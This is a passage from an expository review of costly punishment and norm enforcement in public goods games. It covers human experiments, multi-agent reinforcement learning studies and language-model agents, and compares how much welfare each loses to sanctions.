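Antisocial punishment destroys payoff and also weakens deterrence, which depends on the difference between the penalties for violating and for complying. If contributors in the worked game can expect to lose 6 tokens to antisocial punishment, the advantage of free-riding over contributing, before anyone punishes free-riders, rises from 12 tokens to 18. The others would then have to take more than 18 tokens from a free-rider to deter him.

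Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiment suggested several reasons why players punished above-average contributors. Some players punished by mistake, and some very generous players thought that even above-average contributions were too low. Others wanted to earn more than their rivals or take revenge. The experiment hid each player's past contributions and punishments, so players seeking revenge sometimes had to guess whom to punish and may have picked the wrong person. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* argues that there is little reason to expect higher contributions when players punish to win rather than because they feel unfairly treated.

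Whether punishing high contributors harms the group depends on the norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a game in which contributing was inefficient. Punishment still increased contributions from 1.6 to 5.6 units per round in one comparison and from 0.7 to 3.4 in another. Below-average contributors received 1.20 units of punishment per round, compared with 0.35 for above-average contributors. Punishing high contributors, usually called "antisocial" punishment, would have pushed players toward the more efficient choice of contributing less.

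### One experiment with 360 sets of rules

The experiments described so far differed in many ways at once, including group size, length and what players could see. A comparison between two of them therefore can't isolate the reason for their different results. Alsobay and colleagues addressed this by varying 14 features of the public goods game within a single study of 7,100 online participants:

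- **Basic rules:** the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return to each player per coin contributed (0.06 to 0.7), whether contributions could be partial or had to be all or nothing, and whether the coins started in private accounts (opt-in) or in the public fund (opt-out).
- **Information:** whether players could chat, see others' earnings, learn who had punished or rewarded whom, and know how many rounds remained.
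- **Incentives:** whether punishment and rewards were available, the price of a unit of either, and the effect of each coin spent on punishing or rewarding.

Different groups played each setting with and without punishment, under otherwise identical rules. A learning wave covered 320 conditions, with one group in each. A validation wave then covered 20 new, randomly chosen settings, with 8 to 12 groups for each version. These settings and the planned sample size were registered before data collection.

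To compare games with different stakes, they calculated

normalized efficiency = (group earnings - earnings under full defection) / (earnings under full cooperation - earnings under full defection).

In the worked game, a round with one unpunished free-rider scores (116 - 80) / (128 - 80) = 0.75, and the same round with punishment scores 0.25. The score can fall below 0 if players punish without contributing, and rise above 1 if they can reward one another. Coins removed by punishment count as lost, so the results concern penalties that destroy coins rather than fines that someone receives.

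| Wave | Contributions, no punishment | Contributions, punishment | Efficiency, no punishment | Efficiency, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Validation | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the learning wave, the extra contributions would have raised efficiency by roughly 0.07 if punishment had been free and harmless. Efficiency instead fell by about 0.08, so punishment lowered it by around 0.15, about twice the gain from the extra cooperation. The average loss is less certain in the validation wave, where the estimated effect was -0.043 (95% confidence interval -0.087 to 0.001, p = 0.056).

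These groups already cooperated a great deal without punishment, so punishment could not raise cooperation much. In Fehr and Gächter's partner treatment, subjects contributed only 38% of their tokens without punishment and 85% with it. An increase that large can offset the losses from far more punishment than a rise from 73% to 80% can.

The estimated effect of punishment also varied widely between settings. In the validation wave, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 (44%) in one setting and increased it from 0.63 to 0.81 (29%) in another. Chance probably exaggerates these extremes, because they are the highest and lowest of 20 imprecise estimates. An estimated 37% of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between settings, and the rest reflects sampling error. Statistical tests still found more variation than expected from chance alone.

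### Predicting when punishment helps

Alsobay and colleagues trained several statistical models on the learning wave. Each model predicted a game's efficiency with punishment from its rules and its efficiency without punishment. For this task they used ordinary efficiency, which is group earnings divided by earnings under full cooperation. The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak effects toward zero. It included interactions between pairs of features, so the effect of one rule could depend on another.

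For the 20 validation settings, the model's typical error was 4.5 percentage points, and it explained 53% of the variation relative to a constant prediction based on the learning wave. The average forecast of 53 academics had an error of 6.5 points and explained 2%, while that of 500 laypeople had an error of 6.4 points and explained 5%. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, although the best layperson almost matched it. The model's advantage over the academics' average is uncertain because there were only 20 settings, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference narrowly includes zero.

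The authors measured the importance of each feature by shuffling its values among the validation games and recording how much the model's error grew. This shows how much a feature helps to predict efficiency under punishment, but not whether it makes punishment helpful or harmful. They used a separate analysis to find the direction of each effect:

| Feature | Increase in error when shuffled | Effect on predicted efficiency with punishment |
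|---|---|---|
| Communication | 60% | Higher |
| Opt-out framing | 18% | Higher with partial contributions, lower with all-or-nothing |
| Contribution type | Between 11.5% and 18% | Depends on framing |
| Game length | 11.5% | Higher in longer games, but only with communication |
| Visible earnings | Between 4.6% and 11.5% | Weakens the benefit of longer games with communication |
| Availability of rewards | 4.6% | Higher |

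Communication may help groups agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, which would reduce both retaliation and excessive punishment. A longer game gives such an agreement more time to benefit the group. Showing players each other's earnings might undermine the agreement because they notice that free-riders or non-punishers earn more. The experiment could not test these explanations. Showing earnings also reduced the advantage of opt-out framing when partial contributions were allowed and increased its disadvantage when contributions were all-or-nothing. The paper describes some of these interactions as counterintuitive.

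Communication may be important in the model partly because people who can talk often cooperate more even without punishment. The model includes efficiency without punishment to account for this, but in the learning wave that figure usually came from a single group. If that group did unusually badly by chance, the presence of chat could help predict better results under punishment even if chat did not make punishment more effective. The model's many interactions were also estimated from only 150 matched pairs of games.

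The ratio of impact to cost was the least important feature, with almost no effect on prediction. This seems to conflict with Nikiforakis and Normann, and with the arithmetic above. One possible reason is that players punish more when punishment is cheap, which would offset the savings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more, or that their model may have fitted noise in the learning data. The finding is a weak basis for ignoring the ratio when designing penalties, especially when enforcers follow a fixed rule and would not punish more if punishment became cheaper.

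### Which results could apply to artificial agents

Several of these results follow from payoffs alone and should apply to any agent that learns from reward. A group needs time to recover the payoffs lost to early punishment, and punishing cooperators weakens the incentive to comply. Students or programs that punish without coordinating can take more from a violator than deterrence requires. A designer could prevent this by capping the combined penalty for each violation, whereas human groups may need to talk to agree on a cap.

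People's willingness to punish is harder to transfer to artificial agents. In an earlier version of their paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that free-riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, and suggest that anger makes the threat of punishment credible. Strangers punished even though they were unlikely to meet again. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes another experiment, in which people received no feedback until after the last round and did not punish significantly less. A program that maximises its own reward would have no reason to punish in such cases. Its designer would have to reward it for punishing, build in a punishment rule or give the task to a central regulator.

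Human restraint may not transfer either. People may avoid punishing because it could damage their reputation or provoke retaliation, according to *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*. A program may lack the first concern unless its reward depends on reputation, and it might punish cooperators whenever weakening them improved its own position. Shame, which can make disapproval effective without a fine, also has no counterpart in an agent that responds only to payoff. (Language models trained on human writing may reproduce some of these human patterns.)

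The effect of framing probably also depends on human psychology, because opt-in and opt-out games offer the same choices and payoffs. An agent that calculated the payoffs correctly would treat the two games alike, but one that was still learning might be influenced by where its coins started.

In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, one group of 15 players used the chat to agree to spend all their coins on rewarding one another in every round. Their efficiency score reached 27, compared with 1 for full cooperation, and the researchers excluded the group as an outlier. Artificial agents could copy this strategy, which raises the group's total earnings whenever each coin spent on a reward gives the recipient more than one coin, whether or not anyone contributes to the public fund.

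## Reinforcement learning agents under peer and central penalties

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward over time. A penalty reduces one agent's reward, which can change that agent's policy and therefore the environment in which the others learn. For example, if a fishing agent is fined for taking too much and learns to take less, more fish remain in the lake, and the other agents may then learn to fish more.

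Agents that have to punish one another must also learn how. An agent has no reason to avoid violations until the others punish them reliably, and the others can't do that until they can recognise a violator and reach it. Compliance may therefore come late in training, after a period in which clumsy enforcement lowers the group's total welfare.

### Why a reward-maximising agent would punish

Like human players, learning agents have an incentive to leave costly punishment to others, a problem known as second-order free-riding. In the worked public goods game, a contributor who refuses to spend 2 tokens on punishment keeps 24, while the two who punish end up with 22 each. The free-rider then loses 12 tokens instead of 18 and finishes with 32, the same as he would have earned by contributing. If another contributor also refuses, free-riding again earns more than contributing.

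Researchers have tried paying agents to punish violators, adding a private reward for punishing to each agent's training objective, and having a regulator enforce norms. Each approach loses some welfare to enforcement, but in a different way.

### Taboos in a foraging game

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) rewards agents for punishing others. Eight agents forage in a small grid world for 1,000 steps, collecting berries of 24 colours worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it collects is worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty working out which one was poisonous.

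Each agent can also fire a "punishing beam" at another. In populations with a taboo, an agent that eats a forbidden berry appears in a different colour to the others. An agent that hits a marked agent with the beam gains the points the marked agent loses, and the mark then disappears.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | -20 | -35 | -55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | -35 | -20 |

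The profit of 15 points solves the second-order problem, since hitting a violator earns almost as much as eating four berries. The fine is a transfer, so the group loses only the 20 points that the beam costs. Each berry eaten while poisoned brings in 3 points less than usual, so a correct punishment leaves the group better off if it prevents at least seven berries from being eaten in that state, while a mistaken hit has to prevent at least 19.

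Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents in all three conditions first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, and collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards including the costs of punishment, rose quickly as they did. Agents with a taboo then became better at hitting violators, and the number of correct punishments rose. They began to eat fewer forbidden berries only after that, which made punishments rarer again. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berry.

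The taboo on a harmless berry at first led to more violations and more punishments, as expected with twice as many forbidden berries. But violations later fell faster than in populations with a single taboo and reached a lower level, and agents avoided the poison better throughout. The researchers compared returns in ten periods of training. The extra taboo significantly raised collective return in the third and fourth periods (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), even though the group lost reward by punishing harmless meals. A later advantage (p = 0.022) was not significant after correction for ten comparisons, and by the end of training the return was no higher than with one taboo. Köster and colleagues suggest that the reward lost to enforcing a useless rule may have cancelled the gain, or that agents avoided poison partly by moving more slowly. Slower movement would be a milder form of the waiting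 that penalties produced in NormGym.

The useless taboo probably helped because its violations gave agents more practice at enforcement, which takes the same skills for either taboo. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives this explanation for a later version of the study. The additional taboo also made enforcement more stable. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, at a loss of 55 points each time, but those with two did not. The advantage of having two taboos tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act, though it did not grow steadily with either.

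An arbitrary norm raised total welfare for a while, but only among agents that began with no skill at enforcement. A designer who could train enforcers beforehand would not need such a norm. The environment also identified every violator and rewarded the punisher automatically, so the experiment does not show that agents would invent a useful taboo or find a way to reward its enforcement.

### Learning a norm from other agents' sanctions

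In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) introduced the Classifier Norm Model, in which agents must learn for themselves what the group punishes. Every agent sees a public record of each occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish in a given situation. An agent receives a private bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would, and a private penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would not.

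They tested it in two games. In the first, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group harvests most if everyone plants the same colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. The two halves therefore disagree about what to plant, and all the agents would rather eat than plant. In the second game, agents clean a river that contains two kinds of pollution, and the apples they eat stop growing if they clean both kinds equally.

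Agents in both games punish with a beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second hit follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps. Nobody receives what the target loses, so these penalties only reduce total welfare unless they improve behaviour.

Groups with the classifier earned a higher collective return in both games than groups of standard learning agents. Their agents hit each other about as often in the berry game and more often in the river game, so the gain must have come from using the beam differently rather than from punishing less. Agents also used the beam to drive competitors away from food. The reported return includes what agents lost by being hit but leaves out the private bonuses and penalties, which exist only in the training objective.

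The design makes agents copy whatever pattern of punishment arises early in training. If they start out planting blue berries and punishing those who don't plant, the group can settle on blue, which no agent prefers. Some of the 20 runs of the berry game moved toward this outcome, and returns varied widely between runs. A violation rate measured against each group's own norm could be just as low in a blue group as in a red one, although the blue group would be worse off.

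The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue, collective return rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that agents were still punishing some cooperators by accident, and the classifier learned to label those cooperators as punishable. Another is that it became worse at classifying free-riding once such behavior was rare. In a separate test, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen firsthand earned more than standard agents but less than those with the public record.

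### A boycott by compliant agents

For cases where agents cannot fine or attack one another, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that compliant agents take resources a defector would want. Each compliant agent is trained to maximize its own harvest minus B times the average harvest of the known defectors, where B sets the strength of this boycott.

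In their first experiment, five agents collect apples, and a rule forbids taking more than three at a time. Four agents comply and one takes up to five. A simple program identifies the defector without error. Sun and colleagues report the average harvest per agent over an episode, from which the group totals follow:

| Situation | Each compliant agent | Defector | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 984.7 | none | 4,923.5 |
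| One defector, no boycott | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | 4,967.3 |
| Boycott, B = 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | 4,869.1 |
| Boycott, B = 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 4,689.7 |
| Boycott, B = 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 4,666.1 |
| Boycott, B = 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 4,457.6 |

The defector could earn 984.7 by complying, so a boycott with B = 1 is strong enough to deter it. During the boycott, the group collects about 278 fewer apples per episode than if it tolerated the defector. Once the defector complies, the group still collects about 1% less than it did when the defector went unpunished. This difference may be noise, but the group gains nothing from compliance that would make up for the apples lost during the boycott.

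Another experiment, with ten agents, had a better result for the group. Eight agents always complied, and two could choose whether to comply. Without a boycott, the only stable outcome was for both to defect, which earned them 844.2 each. With a boycott at B = 2, a lone defector's harvest fell from 935.0 to 481.0, and the only stable outcome was for both to comply. They then earned 728.1 each, 14% less than when both defected.

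The other eight probably gained. When one of the two agents defected without a boycott, the compliant one earned 677.4, about 51 less than when both complied. If all nine compliant agents did equally well, the group collected 7,281 apples under full compliance, 7,032 with one unpunished defector and 6,629 with one boycotted defector. A boycott then reduces the harvest by 403 apples per episode and successful deterrence adds 249, so two episodes of compliance more than make up for one episode of boycott. Enforcement was worthwhile in this case because a violation did real harm to the others, whereas in the five-agent game it did very little.

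All these harvests are measured only in apples. They reflect the apples lost to boycotting, because agents that chase a defector's apples collect fewer themselves, but they exclude the private subtraction in the training objective.

The boycott does not fully solve the second-order problem. At B = 1 it reduced each compliant agent's harvest from 976.0 to 949.5, and an agent that obeyed the rule but ignored the boycott might have avoided this loss. Sun and colleagues assume that at least 80% of agents obey the rule and join the boycott. They warn that a stronger boycott could reduce this share because participants would lose more.

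### A regulator that learns

When a central regulator does the punishing, ordinary agents can't leave that work to one another. Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, in *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, recommend a central regulator when retaliation between agents would be undesirable. A self-driving car, for example, may have no safe way to punish another car for reckless overtaking. Their regulator is itself a reinforcement learning agent that sets both the norm and the fine.

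Five agents consume a shared resource that can grow to 50,000 units. After every agent has had a turn, a stock of R units grows by

0.3R(1 - R/50,000).

The resource grows fastest at half of capacity, where it adds 3,750 units per turn, or 750 for each of the five agents. Each agent can take up to 1,500 units per turn, so if all five take the maximum, they remove twice as much as the resource can replace.

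At regular intervals, the regulator sets a consumption limit l and a fine multiplier λ. The system detects every violation, and an agent that takes c units, where c is greater than l, pays a fine of (c - l)(λ + 1) out of its consumption. It keeps l - λ(c - l), so any multiplier above zero immediately leaves it with less than if it had stopped at the limit. For example, if the limit is 750 and λ is 0.5, an agent that takes 1,500 pays 1,125 and keeps 375.

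The regulator observes how much of the resource remains and how recent growth compares with consumption. Its reward is proportional to the group's total consumption in the period just ended. Without the regulator, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in every episode, and with it they largely continued to do so at first. After about 500 episodes, the regulator learned that lowering the limit let the resource recover and increased total consumption. It then moved the limit closer to 750 per agent, and by the end of training consumption was fairly close to the benchmark of 750,000 units per episode (3,750 units of growth, 200 times).

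This reward gives the regulator no reason to seek compliance for its own sake. A regulator rewarded for keeping the violation rate low could have settled on a limit of 1,500, which would have made violations impossible and let the resource collapse.

Cheang and colleagues do not state whether their consumption totals are before or after fines, and they leave out the cost of monitoring and of running the regulator. Deducting fines would probably change the totals little late in training, because agents that obey the limit pay none. Earlier, when agents were still violating the limit, fines could have made net welfare much lower than gross consumption. They also point out that a regulator with a bad objective could use its powers to make everyone worse off.

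### Punishing harder where most agents comply

Peer punishers can waste less if they choose carefully where to punish. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, studied this with simulated agents that tend to copy neighbours who earn more, instead of learning by trial and error. The agents occupy a square grid and play public goods games in overlapping groups of five. Some contribute, some defect, and some contribute and also pay to punish defectors. Contributors who leave punishment to others (second-order free-riders) avoid its cost, so punishers who spend too much earn less than their neighbours and die out.

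In the model, ordinary punishers always impose the same fine, while conditional punishers double both the fine and its cost to themselves in some groups. Lee and colleagues compared a design in which conditional punishers double these amounts when at least half of the group contributes with one in which they do so when fewer than half contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 2.5, and punishing one defector cost 0.4 at the basic rate. Defectors lost their dominance once the basic fine reached about 0.46 in the first design and about 0.54 in the second.

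The difference arises at the borders between contributors and defectors. Punishers surrounded by defectors lose a lot of payoff and convert almost nobody. At a border, a heavy fine can leave a defector with a lower payoff than its contributing neighbours, so it copies one of them. The neighbouring groups then contain more contributors, which triggers heavier fines there too, and cooperation spreads across the grid.

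The gap between 0.46 and 0.54 is a difference in the fine needed to dislodge defectors, not a 15% saving in enforcement costs, as Lee and colleagues describe it. The cost of punishing was 0.4 in both designs, and a conditional punisher incurs twice that whenever it doubles the fine. In a group with two defectors, it spends 1.6 while an ordinary punisher spends 0.8. The study compares two conditional designs, so it does not measure the saving over uniform punishment. Punishment costs reduce individual payoffs and so affect which strategies spread, but the study reports no total for the group.

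The payoff rules still allow a welfare comparison for one case. With a basic fine of 0.5 and a grid that began as four stripes, one for each strategy, punishing harder among contributors eliminated all defectors. Each agent then earned 1.5 per group (2.5 minus its contribution of 1), which was the whole gain from cooperation, and no agent lost payoff to punishment. Punishing harder among defectors left only defectors, who earned nothing. These figures exclude the payoff lost to punishment before the population reached either outcome.

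### Norm learning without fines

Agents can also learn norms without anyone losing payoff to a penalty. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that assume most others follow a shared set of rules. If an agent repeatedly sees others pass up apples they could easily take, it becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking them. When planning, it makes an internal deduction from an action's value for each likely violation. No other agent imposes this deduction, so there are no losses from sanctions to subtract when calculating net welfare.

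According to Oldenburg and Tan, their agents need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. Learning this quickly would avoid much of the early loss seen in the foraging game. But these agents start with a good model of their environment and can see everything the others do. The method also relies on designers to build the internal penalty for violations into the agents. An agent that maximises only its own harvest could learn the same rules and ignore them whenever breaking them increased its harvest.

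*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) describes RAWL·E agents, which receive an internal reward of 0.4 when they improve the well-being of the worst-off agent and lose 0.4 when they could have done so but chose another action. Four agents grow berries on plots of unequal quality and can throw berries to one another. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can survive on its health and stored berries.

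| Average outcome | Standard agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in berries eaten. Total well-being rose by 16% while inequality halved. The welfare figures exclude the internal rewards and penalties, which are not transfers between agents. The internal reward may not fully explain these results. To keep RAWL·E agents from receiving more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues also gave them 0.8 instead of 1 for finding or eating a berry. Throwing a berry earned 0.5 in both groups, so sharing was relatively more attractive to RAWL·E agents even before they considered anyone's well-being.

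## Language-model agents that can punish each other

A language-model agent plays a game by reading a prompt that describes the rules and recent rounds, then writing its move. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while it plays, so a penalty affects its next move only if the prompt mentions the penalty and the model responds to it. A language model that reads the rule and obeys it from the first round could avoid the losses that reinforcement learners incur while they learn.

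These agents also have habits from training that may have little to do with the payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reversed the order in which a prompt listed the two moves of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation by Qwen3-14B fell by 58 percentage points, although the payoffs were the same. An agent this sensitive to the order of its options may not respond to the size of a fine as the deterrence condition predicts.

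### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Each then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Every agent received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took away three. Agents saw their own last five rounds and anonymous records of everyone else's, but they could not talk or recognise one another from round to round. The prompts did not specify a goal.

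The researchers tested four ordinary models and three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They ran one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. Contributions followed four patterns:

- **Rising cooperation:** all four ordinary models.
- **Growing defection:** o1-mini, whose contributions eventually collapsed to zero.
- **No change:** o3-mini at low and medium effort, which stayed near a fixed amount such as 10 tokens.
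- **Instability:** o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which swung between cooperating and defecting.

The reported payoffs include all sanctions, so they measure net welfare and can be used to calculate how much the agents lost to punishment. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four. Without punishment, the average agent would earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token it contributes, which gives 40 if everyone free-rides and 52 if everyone contributes fully. The loss from punishment is the difference between this expected payoff and the reported average.

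| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Payoff per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
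| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The models would rank differently by contribution than by payoff. GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. Llama contributed the most. Its extra 5 tokens over GPT-4o created 3 tokens of surplus, but it lost 4.2 more tokens to punishment. Llama's place behind GPT-4o is uncertain because its payoffs varied a lot between runs. Two reasoning models earned less than they would have if everyone had free-ridden and nobody had punished. o1-mini's loss came entirely from the 28% of choices in which an agent joined the sanctioning group, and was about 12 tokens each time.

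All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people in the human experiment this design is based on punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Llama punished only about six times for every 100 rewards, but its punishments still consumed more than a third of the surplus that its contributions created. This is because a punishment reduces the total payoff by four times what the punisher pays, while a reward leaves the total unchanged.

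The threat of punishment probably did not keep Llama contributing. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the effect of a punishment token from three tokens to one, Llama's average contribution stayed at 18.8, and when they tripled the number of tokens needed to punish, it was 18.5. They ran each variation only once, but contributions should have fallen more if deterrence had been sustaining them. The models' written explanations also suggest that they contributed out of habit or principle. The increasingly cooperative models appealed to cooperation in 91.5% of the explanations they gave for their contributions, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. However, another language model classified these explanations, and a stated reason may not be what produced the choice.

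The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models has weaknesses too. All the reasoning models came from one company, and two of them completed only one run. Payoffs for the two kinds of model also overlap, since GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, earned less than o1-preview, a reasoning model. The study had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable to everyone, so it can't show whether any of these groups would have earned more without them.

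### When every agent faces punishment

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made that comparison with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. In level-k theory, a level-0 player ignores what others are thinking, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. For example, if players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins, a level-0 player picks about 50, a level-1 player 33 and a level-2 player 22. A static player stays at one level for the whole game, so it would not learn from a fine in one round to contribute in the next.

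Groups of four agents played the worked game for ten rounds. In the punishment condition, each agent could spend up to ten tokens punishing each of the others, and each token had the same effect as in that game. The table shows average contributions in the final round. Its last column gives the extra punishment an agent received, over all rounds, for each additional token it contributed.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | No punishment | Punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
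|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | -0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | -2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | -2.32 | -0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | -1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | -2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | -0.51 | -0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Most of the models already gave so much without punishment that their contributions could not have risen by 12 tokens, but all of them could have given more with punishment, and none did. The study reports no payoffs, but net welfare in the final round must have been lower with punishment at every size, because a smaller pot produces less surplus and any punishment also destroys tokens. The amount of the loss is unknown, partly because the software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer.

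At three model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more, but the largest model punished low contributors. The pattern is unstable even within one model, since the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. Teo presents the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication.

Retaliation does not explain who punished whom. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between -0.13 and 0.12. This may be because the agents lacked information about earlier punishments. The published prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, and the published prompts for the contribution decision don't mention punishment. If the agents received nothing else, they had little chance to retaliate, or to contribute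 more out of fear of being punished.

Teo also tested four names for the same sanction, with identical costs and effects:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The harshest word for the sanction did not reduce contributions, and at three of the four model sizes it produced the highest contributions. Teo concludes that the sanction's economic cost, rather than the word's meaning, lowers cooperation. But the choice of word often changed contributions more than adding the sanction did. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 depending on the label, while adding a sanction called a "deduction" changed them by only 2.18. At 7 billion, calling it a "fee"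 put contributions slightly above the level without a sanction. The main finding that punishment lowers contributions therefore depends partly on what the punishment is called.

Bin Tareaf found a similar pattern with twelve open models under almost the same rules. Punishment reduced final-round contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, by up to 53% of the endowment. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of -0.84), although falling contributions could also have prompted more punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

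That study also measured contributions rather than net welfare, but its figures for spending on punishment allow a rough estimate of net welfare. Median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Since each point spent removes three more, this destroys about 10 points per agent per round, while going from no contributions to full contributions would create only 12. Punishment at that rate could make up for the loss only by turning a group of near-total free-riders into near-total contributors. Most of these models contributed at least half of their endowment without punishment.

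### Why the findings differ

The high contributions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* do not contradict the declines in the other two studies, because the ordinary models may have contributed out of habit. The rules also differed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents leave the sanctioning group, so those that stayed may already have been more willing to cooperate. They also offered rewards, which the ordinary models strongly preferred and which did not reduce the group's total payoff. Teo offered only punishment and did not let agents leave.

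Information is another likely reason. Agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* saw the punishments and rewards they had received and their own earlier explanations, so they could connect a low contribution with a loss. The models also differed in ability, as most of the Qwen models were much smaller than the commercial ones. There is little reason to think that 15 rounds instead of 10 would have changed the result, because Teo's agents hardly changed their behaviour even when the prompt announced the last round.

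Both studies suggest that models which calculate more may cooperate less. Within the Qwen family, the largest model had the lowest final contributions, with and without punishment. The division between reasoning and ordinary models looks less important in more recent results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in social dilemmas played only once, and all of them consistently defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. Changing the rules restored cooperation, most reliably when agents could sign contracts to pay one another for particular actions or let a mediator act for them. Such contracts can make defection unprofitable without reducing the total payoff, because the payments are transfers between agents.

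### Central enforcement in groups and markets

A single enforcer could avoid the badly aimed punishment seen among peers. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one of five agents the manager in a 20-round public goods game. The manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token lowered or raised the target's payoff by three. xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. For Alibaba's Qwen Plus, the rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%.

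Much of this increase probably came from talking, since only the groups with managers could exchange messages. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed messages but no manager, Grok reached 95% and Qwen 62%. A fairer test used mixed groups that could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, contributions were positive in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, this share was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen and half a point lower in the one that did not. A manager seems to help when the group contains an agent that would otherwise defect. The estimates without a manager come from two runs per mixture, and any contribution above zero counted as cooperation.

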